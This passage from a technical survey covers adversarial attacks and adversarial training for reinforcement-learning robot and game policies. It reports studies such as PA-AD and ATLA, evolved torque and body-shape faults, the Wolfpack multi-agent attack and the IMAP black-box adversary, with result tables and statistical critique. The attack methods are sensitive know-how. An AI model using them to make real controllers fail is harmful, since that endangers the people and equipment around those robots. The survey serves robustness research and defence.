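Each method outperformed the other against the adversary it had trained with, but PA-ATLA's lead was much larger. ATLA led by 71 to 243 points against the directly learned adversary, which is small compared with the variation between episodes. Against PA-AD, PA-ATLA led by more than 1,000 points on every robot, including 2,766 on Ant. PA-ATLA also did clearly better against Robust Sarsa on Hopper and Walker2D, although neither method had trained against that attack.

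On Hopper, PA-ATLA's 1,289-point advantage over ATLA under PA-AD overstates its worst-case gain, which was about 300 points. The most damaging attack on the PA-ATLA policy, the directly learned adversary, reduced its return to 1,529, while ATLA's lowest return was 1,232.

Access to the gradients also seems to make the adversary easier to train. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each adversary against an ordinary walker, which earns about 4,500 points without an attack. With the directly learned adversary, only one combination reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000 points, and most left it above 4,000. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the combinations reduced it to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. An adversary that depends so heavily on its settings may do little harm during much of ATLA's training, and so leave the victim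 poorly prepared.

This sensitivity also complicates the comparison. For ATLA, Sun and colleagues kept the settings of ordinary PPO and tuned only the exploration bonus, so broader tuning might have produced a stronger adversary and a more robust victim. Their ATLA baseline included the LSTM and the penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the adversary only if PA-ATLA had both too. As in the attack experiments, part of PA-AD's advantage may come from its smaller search space.

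In a second comparison, Sun and colleagues cut training from 5 million steps to 2 million on the three smaller robots, and from 10 million to 5 million on Ant. PA-ATLA again did much better than ATLA under PA-AD, with returns between about 1,000 and 2,400 points compared with −18 to 856. On Ant, PA-ATLA scored 2,403 with half the training, far more than ATLA's 220 with all of it. On the other three robots, inside access did not make up for the lost training, because the shorter PA-ATLA run ended below the full ATLA run.

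An experiment on the Atari game BankHeist compared PA-AD with adversaries that also use gradients but do not plan ahead. The victims learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another policy-gradient method, and were tested against PA-AD with ε = 3/255.

| Training method (A2C on BankHeist) | No attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,228 | 284 |
| Attacked with MAD | 743 | 403 |
| Attacked with FGSM | 948 | 521 |
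| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 1,029 | 644 |
| Attacked with PA-AD | 1,076 | 757 |

Training against PA-AD gave the highest score under attack and lowered the ordinary score less than training against the single-step attacks did. Its lead over the penalty was smaller than the variation between episodes, and the resulting policy had the advantage of facing a familiar attack. The comparison shows the value of a trained adversary over a short-sighted one when both have the victim's gradients. Because it included no ATLA policy, it doesn't measure what the gradients contribute.

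### Letting the adversary read activations

Casper and colleagues tested a more limited form of inside access. Their white-box adversary received no gradients, only the victim's action and the activations of its last hidden layer as extra inputs. In their football experiments, activations had let adversaries learn about ten times faster against a frozen victim. Speed could matter even more in RARL, because the victim changes after every round and a black-box adversary has to find out by trial and error how its behaviour has changed. But the white-box adversary also has to keep relearning how to interpret the activations as the victim's parameters change.

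The 2023 workshop paper compared ordinary training, RARL with three black-box adversaries, and RARL with three white-box adversaries. Casper and colleagues used SAC to train 40 policies of each type for 2 million steps on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, then kept the 20 with the best final performance. They tested these without an adversary under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction. On HalfCheetah, the mass ranged from a fifth to three times its normal value. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the white-box policies did better.

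| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return, no adversary in training | 902 | 673 |
| Mean return, black-box RARL | 914 | 645 |
| Mean return, white-box RARL | 1,019 | 716 |
| p-value, white-box RARL over no adversary | 0.085 | 0.095 |
| p-value, white-box RARL over black-box RARL | 0.111 | 0.009 |

White-box RARL had the highest mean on both robots, about 11% above black-box RARL. The difference on HalfCheetah is very uncertain. With 20 policies per group, a p-value of 0.111 implies a standard error of about 85 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 65 points to a gain of about 275.

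The Hopper result looks stronger partly because the black-box policies there did worse than policies trained with no adversary. That shortfall accounts for 28 of the 71 points between white-box and black-box RARL. White-box RARL scored 43 points higher than ordinary training, with a p-value of 0.095. Black-box RARL gave almost no benefit on HalfCheetah and none on Hopper, so the experiment did not reproduce the improvement that Pinto and colleagues had reported, and black-box RARL was a weak baseline for judging white-box RARL.

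Casper and colleagues ran four tests, so a simple correction for multiple testing multiplies each p-value by four. This raises the Hopper p-value to 0.036, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. With two-sided tests, which also allow for the possibility that inside access does harm, the corrected value would be about 0.07.

The selection of policies weakens the result further. Keeping only the better half of each group hides frequent failures and favours methods whose results vary widely. The remaining policies also vary less than a fresh set of 40 would, so an ordinary test understates the uncertainty. In the extreme case, where returns are normally distributed and the policies rank the same in training as under altered physics, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the one in the test. The Hopper p-value would then rise from 0.009 to about 0.04 before any correction for the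 four tests. If the two rankings were unrelated, the selection would not affect the p-value. The actual effect is probably between these two cases.

The later version of the paper, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, replaced this experiment with a new one. Casper and colleagues trained 50 HalfCheetah policies of each type with PPO for 2.5 million steps and kept the best 25 of each. This time both kinds of RARL made the policies more robust to altered mass and friction than ordinary training did (p = 0.036 for white-box RARL), but there was no sign of a difference between the two kinds. The text no longer includes a result for Hopper, although a figure caption still mentions Hopper and groups of 20, apparently left over from the workshop paper.

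The two experiments used different learning algorithms, so they do not directly contradict each other. However, the advantage of inside access disappeared in the later one, which had more policies and a black-box baseline that worked. Activations may add little in HalfCheetah because its state consists of 17 readings and its policy is a small network, so a black-box adversary can soon learn to predict the victim's actions. In the football game, by contrast, the adversary had to interpret large maps of the pitch.

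Both versions tested the policies only under altered physics, with no adversary present. If training against white-box adversaries had made the policies harder to attack, these tests could have missed it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether and how such adversaries can improve robustness.

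## Training against adversaries found by evolutionary search

RARL's adversary learns by policy gradient and can push the robot differently in each posture. A fault such as a worn motor or a bent leg stays the same throughout an episode, so a few numbers can fully describe it. Developers can look for the worst such fault with an evolutionary search, which tries many candidates, keeps the most harmful and varies them to make new ones.

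### Why the return has no usable derivative

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, attacked the motors of simulated walking robots. When the policy commands a torque a<sub>j</sub> at joint j, the attacked joint delivers

$$a_j'=(1+\delta_j)\,a_j,\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

The scaling δ is fixed for the whole episode. With ε = 0.5, each motor can deliver 0.5 to 1.5 times the commanded torque. The attacker searches for the δ that gives the lowest expected return.

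Knowing the victim's parameters is not enough to compute the derivative of that return. The disturbance acts after the policy has chosen its torques, so its effect passes through the simulator's physics and then through the policy again at every later step. Contact with the ground makes this effect jump suddenly, because a foot either touches the floor at a given moment or misses it, and a fall ends the episode. A slightly larger torque may therefore change nothing or reduce the return by hundreds of points. An attacker could differentiate a critic instead, as the MAS attack does. But an ordinary critic estimates the return from one altered action followed by undisturbed behaviour, whereas a faulty motor alters all the later actions as well.

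Evolutionary search needs only the returns. It is a black-box method that works with any policy the attacker can run in the simulator.

### Differential evolution

Differential evolution starts with a population of N random disturbances δ<sup>(1)</sup>, …, δ<sup>(N)</sup>, each within the budget. In every generation, the program gives each member of the population a challenger:

1. Mutation takes the most harmful disturbance found so far and adds a scaled difference between two randomly chosen members:

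$$v^{(i)}=\delta_{\text{best}}+F\big(\delta^{(r_1)}-\delta^{(r_2)}\big),\qquad 0.5<F\le 1$$

2. Crossover copies each entry of the challenger u<sup>(i)</sup> from the mutant v<sup>(i)</sup> with probability 0.7 and from the existing member δ<sup>(i)</sup> otherwise. One randomly chosen entry always comes from the mutant.
3. The program clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. The victim walks for M episodes under the challenger, and the program averages the returns.
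5. The challenger replaces the existing member if the victim's average return is no higher:

$$\delta^{(i)}\leftarrow u^{(i)}\quad\text{if}\quad \bar C(u^{(i)})\le \bar C(\delta^{(i)}),\qquad \bar C(\delta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}C^{(m)}(\delta)$$

Here C<sup>(m)</sup> is the return in episode m. For example, suppose a robot has two joints, ε = 0.5, the best disturbance so far is (0.4, −0.3), the two random members are (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3), and F is 0.8. The mutant is (0.4, −0.3) + 0.8 × (0.3, −0.2) = (0.64, −0.46). If crossover takes the first entry from the mutant and the second from an existing member (−0.2, 0.1), the challenger is (0.64, 0.1), which clipping reduces to (0.5, 0.1).

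The differences between members set the step size, so the search takes large steps while the members are spread widely and smaller steps as they gather around one harmful disturbance. The attacker does not have to choose a step size in advance.

Averaging over several episodes makes a mediocre disturbance less likely to survive by luck. In a later test with the four-legged Ant, a PPO policy's return under attack had a standard deviation of about 1,750 points between episodes, so even the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 175 points.

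### Scaled torques and uneven legs

Otomo and colleagues compared differential evolution with random search and with gradient descent using finite-difference estimates. The victims were PPO policies for Ant, which has eight joints, and for Humanoid, which has 17. Each candidate's score was an average over 100 episodes. All three methods had the same search time, about 21 hours for Ant and 37.5 for Humanoid.

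On Ant, differential evolution found the most harmful disturbance and converged fastest. The gradient method started from no disturbance, where small changes in torque may barely affect the return, so its gradient estimates there could have been mostly noise. It also had to try a change at every joint before each gradient step, which takes at least 900 episodes on Ant if each trial averages the return over 100 episodes.

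With a population of 120, the evolved attack greatly reduced Ant's return once ε reached 0.3. At ε = 0.5, it strongly changed the torques in three legs and barely changed those in the fourth. Most of the final population increased the torques at the hip and ankle of the leg that Ant mainly used for walking, and the extra vertical force tended to make Ant fall.

Humanoid kept its return at every strength up to 0.5, even with a population of 255. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the robot had fallen often during training and learned to stay up. Or the search may have failed, since differential evolution did no better than random search on this robot.

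A companion study by Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, used the same search to change the length or thickness of body parts. Changing lengths by at most 5% cut the walker's return by 82%. The worst shape had a right thigh almost 5% longer than normal and a left thigh almost 5% shorter, which threw the robot off balance. The worst thickness change made every part thicker, and so made the robot heavier, but it reduced the return less. Ant's return fell by 60% with changes in length and hardly fell with changes in thickness.

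Humanoid was the most fragile of the three. Changes of 1% in either length or thickness significantly reduced its return, and changes of 10% brought the return close to zero. This policy was trained separately with a slightly different reward, so the two Humanoid results are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer who had tested only the torques could easily have thought this type of robot was safe.

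Both studies attacked already trained policies, and neither trained a defence. They present the search as a way to find weaknesses before a robot is deployed.

### Counting the episodes

The total number of episodes in a search is the population size times the number of generations times the episodes per candidate. The table lists the settings for the body-shape study and for a 2024 study of torque attacks. The torque totals are based on an assumed 100 episodes per candidate, the number used in the 2022 torque study.

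| Search | Parts or joints | Population | Generations | Episodes per candidate | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape, Walker2D | 7 | 14 | 100 | 50 | 70,000 |
| Body shape, Ant | 13 | 26 | 100 | 50 | 130,000 |
| Body shape, Humanoid | 19 | 38 | 100 | 50 | 190,000 |
| Torque, Hopper | 3 | 45 | 30 | 100 | 135,000 |
| Torque, HalfCheetah | 6 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 270,000 |
| Torque, Ant | 8 | 120 | 30 | 100 | 360,000 |

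These totals leave out the initial population. The published algorithms also measure each existing member again when its challenger arrives, which would roughly double the totals. The smallest search in the table takes up to 70 million steps if the walker stays upright, while Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy in 20 million. On a real robot, 70,000 eight-second walks would take six and a half days of continuous running. Running several simulators in parallel shortens the search but does not reduce the number of episodes.

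The population size grows with the number of values to search, with two candidates per body part and 15 per joint. A fixed scaling keeps the number of values small. If the attacker instead chose a new scaling for each of the walker's six torques at each of 1,000 steps, it would have to search 6,000 values. At 15 candidates per value and 100 episodes per candidate, a single generation would take nine million episodes. Differential evolution is therefore much better suited to lasting faults than to disturbances that respond to each posture.

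Evolutionary search requires even more simulation when used for adversarial training, because the victim policy keeps changing. A disturbance that makes the current policy fail may be harmless after another 100,000 training steps, but repeating the whole search that often would take far more simulation than the training itself.

### Training on evolved disturbances

The same research group later tried to use evolved torque attacks for training. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without practising in the environment. These policies were especially fragile. On HalfCheetah, the evolved attack reduced the average return of three offline methods from 10,814 to 595, while the average for three methods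 that had practised in the simulator fell from 7,187 to 4,180.

Ayabe and colleagues then applied the disturbances to the recorded actions and trained new policies on the altered recordings. On HalfCheetah, the average return dropped to 857 without an attack and to 21 under attack. The recordings still contained the rewards and movements that had followed the original actions, so the policies learned that the altered torques worked well. A policy that copies such torques probably makes the robot behave as if it were under attack even when it isn't.

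Correcting for a faulty motor also requires actions that the recordings may not contain. If a joint delivers only 70% of the commanded torque, the policy has to command about 1.43 (1/0.7) times the torque it needs. Offline methods penalise actions that differ greatly from the recorded ones, because offline training can't test them.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, therefore trained the policy with the faults. They first trained it on undisturbed recordings, then ran differential evolution against it once and stored the resulting disturbances. Finally, they trained the policy in the simulator for another million steps, applying a stored disturbance to each action with probability q. They set q to 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and removed the penalty for deviating from the recorded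 actions.

The table gives average scores from five training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Each cell shows the score without an attack, then the score when an evolved disturbance affects every action.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch with evolved disturbances | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
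| Recordings, then practice without disturbances | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Recordings, then practice with random disturbances | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Recordings, then practice with evolved disturbances | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Training with evolved disturbances gave the highest score under attack on all three robots. But random disturbances, which need no search, provided 61% of the improvement over undisturbed training on Hopper, 75% on HalfCheetah and 40% on Ant. On HalfCheetah, evolved disturbances improved the score by less than four points more than random ones did. Training with random disturbances also gave better scores than training with evolved ones, both without an attack and under random disturbances.

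Running the search only once saves computation, but the stored disturbances can become less effective as the policy changes. After further training without any disturbances, HalfCheetah and Ant scored 29 and 54 points higher under attack. This training may have made the policies more robust, as the 2024 comparison would suggest, or the attack may have suited the original policies better than the changed ones. Ayabe and colleagues generated new disturbances for the tests, but if they also ran that search against the original policies, a search against the final policies could find more damaging ones.

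They judged efficiency by the amount of practice after the search. A million steps equal 1,000 full-length episodes, but one Hopper search with the 2024 settings takes 135,000 episodes, and repeating it ten times during practice would take 1.35 million. A developer who already has a fast simulator may accept this, but offline training appeals mainly to people who want to avoid so many trials.

#### Adjusting how often the faults occur

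A second experiment varied q during training. One schedule raised it steadily, while the other adjusted it after each evaluation:

$$q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(\bar R_n-\bar R_{n-1}),\qquad \bar R_n=\beta R_n+(1-\beta)\bar R_{n-1}$$

R<sub>n</sub> is the policy's score at evaluation n, β controls how strongly the running average R̄ follows the newest score, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Unless q reaches 0 or 1, it equals its starting value plus η times the total rise in R̄. The evaluations include disturbances at the current q, so if a higher q hurts the policy too much, the score falls, which lowers q.

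After three million steps, the two schedules' scores under attack were within 2.4 points of each other on every robot. Without an attack, the adjusted schedule did better, scoring 97.5 against 76.5 on Hopper, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. But its Hopper score was only 75.0 at two million steps, so its lead on that robot may be partly due to when training stopped.

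### Evolving attackers that differ

Evolutionary search can also produce attackers that respond to the situation, if each member of the population is a policy. ROMANCE (Lei Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, training a cooperating team against a population of evolved attackers. According to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker picks one team member and replaces its action with the one that the member's own value network rates lowest. It can do this at most K times per episode, so it has to choose when to attack.

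The attackers need the members' action scores but not their gradients. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of team robustness that compares later methods with ROMANCE, lists two terms in the attackers' training loss. One lowers the team's return, and the other makes the attackers differ from each other. The second term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for n attackers ν<sub>1</sub>, …, ν<sub>n</sub> is

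$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\nu_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\bar\nu(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],\qquad \bar\nu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nu_i .$$

Suppose that each of three attackers always picks one particular team member. The divergence is zero if they all pick the same one, 0.64 if only two agree, and ln 3, or about 1.10, if all three differ. The term therefore discourages duplicate attackers.

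ROMANCE's attackers can also become outdated as the team improves. Macop, a related method from *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023), addresses this by evolving new opponents against the latest version of the trained agents. These opponents are teammates that are hard to coordinate with. They score higher for working well with some suitable partner, differing from the rest of the population, and working badly with the agents in training. Without the first criterion, the search could fill the population with teammates that sabotage every team.

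The agents then learn to work with the new teammates, and the cycle repeats until the search finds no more teammates they cannot work with. Learning to handle the newest teammates can erase what the agents learned from earlier ones. Macop therefore limits changes to the shared part of the network and adds a separate output layer for a new group if the existing layers handle it much worse. Across eight scenarios, Yuan and colleagues report an average improvement of nearly 20% over several other methods. That result is for the complete method, including the extra output layers, and for unfamiliar teammates rather than attackers.

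### A coordinated attack on ROMANCE-trained teams

Lee and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. They trained the teams with QMIX, which trains a value network for each agent and combines the networks' outputs into a single value for the team, Q<sup>tot</sup>.

The Wolfpack attack exploits the way teammates help each other. It first replaces one randomly chosen agent's action with the one that most lowers Q<sup>tot</sup>. It then uses a derivative of Q<sup>tot</sup> to estimate which other agents would change their behaviour most in response, and attacks those agents for the next three steps. A separate network predicts future states so that the attack can start when it would do the most harm. Wolfpack does not use evolutionary search, and it needs white-box access, including to the combined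 value network, which the team needs only for training.

WALL means training a team against Wolfpack. The table gives average win rates over the six battles, with five training runs per method. Every team started from the same kind of QMIX policy, already trained for one million steps, and then trained for three million more. The attackers in the tests came from different random seeds than those in training.

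| Attacks in training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One learned adversary (RARL) | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Population without evolution | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Evolved population (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

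ROMANCE's win rate against evolved attackers was six percentage points higher than that of teams trained against an ordinary population. Its lead over them against Wolfpack was only 0.6 points. Teams trained on random attacks did slightly better than ROMANCE against Wolfpack, but their results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. The measured benefit of evolving the population was therefore mostly against the kind of attacker ROMANCE had trained with.

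The average also hides large differences between battles. Under Wolfpack, ROMANCE-trained teams won 98.6% of the time in the battle of three stalkers against three zealots, but only 28.6% with eight marines on each side. In the marine battle, Wolfpack can alter ten actions over four steps, one in the first step and three in each of the others. An attacker that targets one agent at a time can alter only four. ROMANCE never trained its teams for several simultaneous failures, and part of Wolfpack's strength may simply come from causing more failures.

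WALL had the advantage of training against Wolfpack when it scored 93.4% against that attack, but it also beat ROMANCE against ROMANCE's own attackers. In further tests on two of the battles, Lee and colleagues varied the attack used for training. Choosing the first target to do the most immediate harm made the attack slightly stronger in one battle, but trained less robust teams than choosing the target at random. Teams also became less robust when the attacks always came at the few most damaging moments, or when their timing was almost random.

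## Whether a defence holds against the other kind of attack

ROMANCE-trained teams performed much better against evolved attackers than against Wolfpack, which uses the team's networks. A developer rarely knows which kind of attacker a policy will face. To test how well a defence works against other attackers, the developer can train the policy against one adversary, freeze the policy's parameters, and attack it with a different adversary.

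Whether a defence holds against the other kind of attack depends on whether that attack can adapt to the hardened victim. An old attack is one prepared without this victim, such as random noise or an opponent trained against an earlier version. A fresh attack is optimised again from the start against the hardened victim. Testing with an old attack can easily make the victim look safer than it is. For example, the robot that braced for a push from the front lost no points to that push, but lost 4 when the adversary pushed from a different side.

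Three studies provide many of the missing comparisons. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained black-box adversaries against hardened robots. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked hardened Go programs. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the images that Atari policies receive. A dash in the grid below marks a combination without clear evidence.

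| How the victim trained | White-box attack | Old or fixed black-box attack | Fresh black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting under gradient attacks | Mixed (Zhang and colleagues; Schott and colleagues) | Held against random noise on one task (Fan and colleagues) | Inconsistent (Fan and colleagues) |
| Penalty or bounds computed from its parameters | Held in part (Liang and colleagues) | Often worse than ordinary training on altered images (Korkmaz) | Held in part (Zheng and colleagues; Fan and colleagues) |
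| Learned adversary without inside access (ATLA) | Weak against PA-AD (Sun and colleagues) | – | Held in part, with the penalty added (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Learned adversary with the victim's gradients (PA-ATLA) | Held better than ATLA (Sun and colleagues) | – | About the same as ATLA (Sun and colleagues) |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | Held in part (Lee and colleagues) | – | – |
| Opponents found by black-box play | – | Held (Gleave and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues) | Failed (Gleave and colleagues; Tseng and colleagues) |

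### Black-box adversaries that explore

Zheng and colleagues' attacker has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters, activations or training rewards. It reads the current state, adds a perturbation within the budget, and learns only whether the victim completes its task.

Their starting point was the directly learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which explores by adding random noise to its own output. Against a hardened walker, nearly all these variations leave the robot walking, so the adversary gets little sign of which ones are promising. The new method, the intrinsically motivated adversarial policy (IMAP), also rewards the adversary for trying something new. It maximises the damage plus τ times a bonus, and comes in four versions:

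- The state-coverage bonus rewards the adversary for driving the victim into as wide a variety of states as possible.
- The policy-coverage bonus rewards states unlike those that any earlier version of the adversary reached.
- The risk bonus rewards the adversary for keeping the victim close to a chosen bad state, by default the state in which the episode starts.
- The divergence bonus rewards the adversary for acting differently from a network that imitates its own earlier versions.

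The coverage bonuses require an estimate of how familiar a state is. IMAP measures the distance from the state to its K-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states and uses the inverse of that distance as the density. If the distance is 0.5 for a leaning posture and 0.05 for an upright one, the leaning posture counts as ten times rarer. This calculation uses only states the attacker has observed.

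A bonus can also distract the adversary from doing damage. An optional correction therefore sets its weight to

$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_k},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\eta\,(J_{k+1}-J_k),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where J<sub>k</sub> is now the adversary's own score after update k. With λ = 0 and η = 5, a fall of 0.2 in that score raises λ to 1 and halves the weight of the bonus. On a task where a four-legged robot crosses a map of four rooms, the risk version left the victim with a score of 0.74 without the correction and 0.22 with it.

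Exploration helps the adversary most when feedback is rare. On a version of the walking task that rewards only reaching a distant line, the directly learned adversary lowered the victim's score from 0.95 to 0.85 in five million steps, while the risk version lowered it to −0.04 in half a million. In the game where a runner has to pass a blocker, IMAP stopped the runner in 83.91% of episodes, compared with 59.64% for Zheng and colleagues' rerun of the 2019 attack. But Gleave and colleagues originally reported 86% for the best of their five runs of that attack, so the improvement may partly reflect a weak rerun.

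#### What IMAP did to hardened robots

The IMAP attack cut the return of policies trained with WocaR by 54% on Hopper, 34% on Walker2D and 38% on HalfCheetah. The paper's abstract reports cuts of 34–54% on four tasks, but its results include WocaR on only these three. The walker trained with WocaR had a low posture, but it still leaned forward under the attack until it fell.

The bonuses account for only a small part of this damage. Without them, the directly learned adversary cut the three returns by 49%, 31% and 29%. Each IMAP figure comes from the most damaging of four versions, and that version was different each time. On Hopper, a tester who tried only the risk version would have measured a return of 2,917 instead of 1,646.

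These victims appear to be the same released policies that Sun and colleagues and Liang and colleagues attacked, because the budgets and the returns without an attack are identical. The results can therefore be compared. In each cell below, the figure before the slash is the lowest return in those earlier tests, which included PA-AD and other white-box attacks, and the figure after it is the lowest return under IMAP.

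| Defence | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 856 / 1,282 | 1,042 / 3,072 | 2,512 / 2,984 | −1,296 / 2,643 |
| RADIAL | 1,439 / 1,647 | 1,395 / 4,377 | 2,674 / 1,641 | 1,544 / – |
| WocaR | 2,390 / 1,646 | 2,722 / 2,740 | 4,269 / 3,734 | 3,164 / – |
| ATLA with the penalty | 1,232 / 1,536 | 1,224 / 2,868 | 2,576 / 4,202 | 220 / 2,611 |

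The earlier attacks did more damage than IMAP in 11 of the 14 comparisons, often by more than 1,000 points. Tested with IMAP alone, the RADIAL walker would have seemed almost unharmed. In the other three comparisons, IMAP did more damage than any of the earlier attacks, including the white-box ones, even though it had no inside access. Two of those three are on HalfCheetah, where the comparison is less certain because the two teams may have counted rewards differently. For the ordinary HalfCheetah policy under attack, Zheng and colleagues report a return of exactly 0, with no variation, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported −660.

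ATLA's defence relies heavily on the penalty and the memory that its strongest version adds. Zheng and colleagues also tested ATLA without these additions, using a new adversary of the same kind it had trained against.

| Return under a fresh directly learned adversary | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 80 | 1,253 | 0 | 351 |
| ATLA alone | 875 | 1,163 | 1,696 | 0 |
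| ATLA with the penalty and memory | 1,585 | 3,508 | 4,170 | 3,125 |

On Walker2D and Ant, policies trained with plain ATLA (alternating training with a learned adversary) did no better than ordinarily trained ones, even against a new adversary of the same type as the one they had trained with.

### An attacker who has only recordings

Fan and colleagues also ran their demonstration-guided attack against hardened controllers that other researchers had released, retraining the attacker's models for each one. The table gives the average number of safety violations per episode at ε = 0.10, so a lower number means a better defence.

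| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained under attacks that use the reward critic | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained under attacks that use the cost critic | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained under random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| State-adversarial penalty, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| State-adversarial penalty, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
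| State-adversarial penalty, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | – |

The penalty on changes in the action reduced violations in every case shown. Fan and colleagues left out one case because that controller earned almost no reward even without an attack. The penalty also lowered the returns of other controllers. On DroneRun, the return without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

Adversarially trained controllers withstood random noise much better than a new, demonstration-guided attack. On CarCircle, random noise caused 48 violations in the ordinary controller and between 0.1 and 15 in the three trained under disturbances. The demonstration-guided attack still caused 65 to 72 in those three.

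On DroneRun, the ordinary controller's 65.6 violations are a misleading baseline that makes adversarial training appear harmful. The attack through the surrogate worked badly on that controller. In a separate test at the same budget, random noise caused 128.8 violations in it, and the same constraint objective with its own gradients caused 267.1. The adversarially trained controllers had 108 to 259 violations, which is no worse than the ordinary controller did under the attack that used its own gradients.

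The hardened "klmc" controller on CarCircle gives a rare direct comparison of attacks with and without access to the victim's gradients. The attack caused 7.5 violations with the gradients and 0.8 without them. Either attack caused roughly 100 in the ordinary controller, so the defence worked against both. But a developer who had run only the black-box test would have underestimated the remaining risk about ninefold. Each result comes from one trained controller, and another training run could give different numbers.

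Some controllers were safer because they drove more slowly. On CarRun, controllers trained with a different algorithm scored 721 to 794 points, compared with 853 for the faster controller. They committed no violations with ε up to 0.10, whether or not the attacker had their gradients. At 0.20 they committed 29 to 68 violations, compared with 257 for the faster controller. Driving more slowly helps against any attacker because the perturbation has to change the car's speed by more to cause a violation.

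Fan and colleagues also tried to weaken the attack by corrupting the recordings with noisy observations, noisy actions or episodes from a random policy. On DroneCircle, this reduced violations in 14 of 15 cases but made the recordings far less useful for legitimate imitation. On DroneRun with ε up to 0.10, the corrupted recordings made the attack between 2.4 and 25 times as damaging. In 40 of 54 cases, attacks built from recordings of undefended controllers caused more violations in defended controllers than random noise did.

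### Image changes that ignore the victim

Korkmaz tested changes that use no information about the victim: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of one to three pixels or a slight change of perspective. The measure is the share of the possible score that a policy loses,

$$I=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\min}} .$$

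These image changes often damaged ordinary policies as much as the optimised Carlini–Wagner attack did. In the game JamesBond, for example, that attack had an impact of 0.45, while each image change had an impact of at least 0.63.

The hardened policies used RADIAL or the DQN version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, although neither makes the policy act on attacked images. With the same settings as before, nearly every policy failed on BankHeist and Pong. Every change except blur had an impact of at least 0.88 on all three kinds of policy, which leaves little basis for ranking them. Under blur, the hardened policies did better than the ordinary policy on Pong. On BankHeist, blur had an impact of only 0.003 on the penalised policy, compared with 0.983 on the ordinary policy.

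The evidence that ordinary training is more robust comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of each pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected the ordinarily trained one. Ordinarily trained policies also did better over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

These results do not contradict the protection the penalty aims to provide, because the brightness shift appears to exceed the budget used in training. The other brightness settings run as high as 275, which implies a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, a shift of 3.1 is about three times the budget of 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues used on Pong. But the ordinary policy coped without special training, so the hardening seems to have added a weakness. Korkmaz suggests that gradient attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, and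 that training against fine detail leaves a policy more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. The frequency measurements fit this explanation, but no experiment tested it by training policies on different kinds of detail.

### Old opponents and new ones

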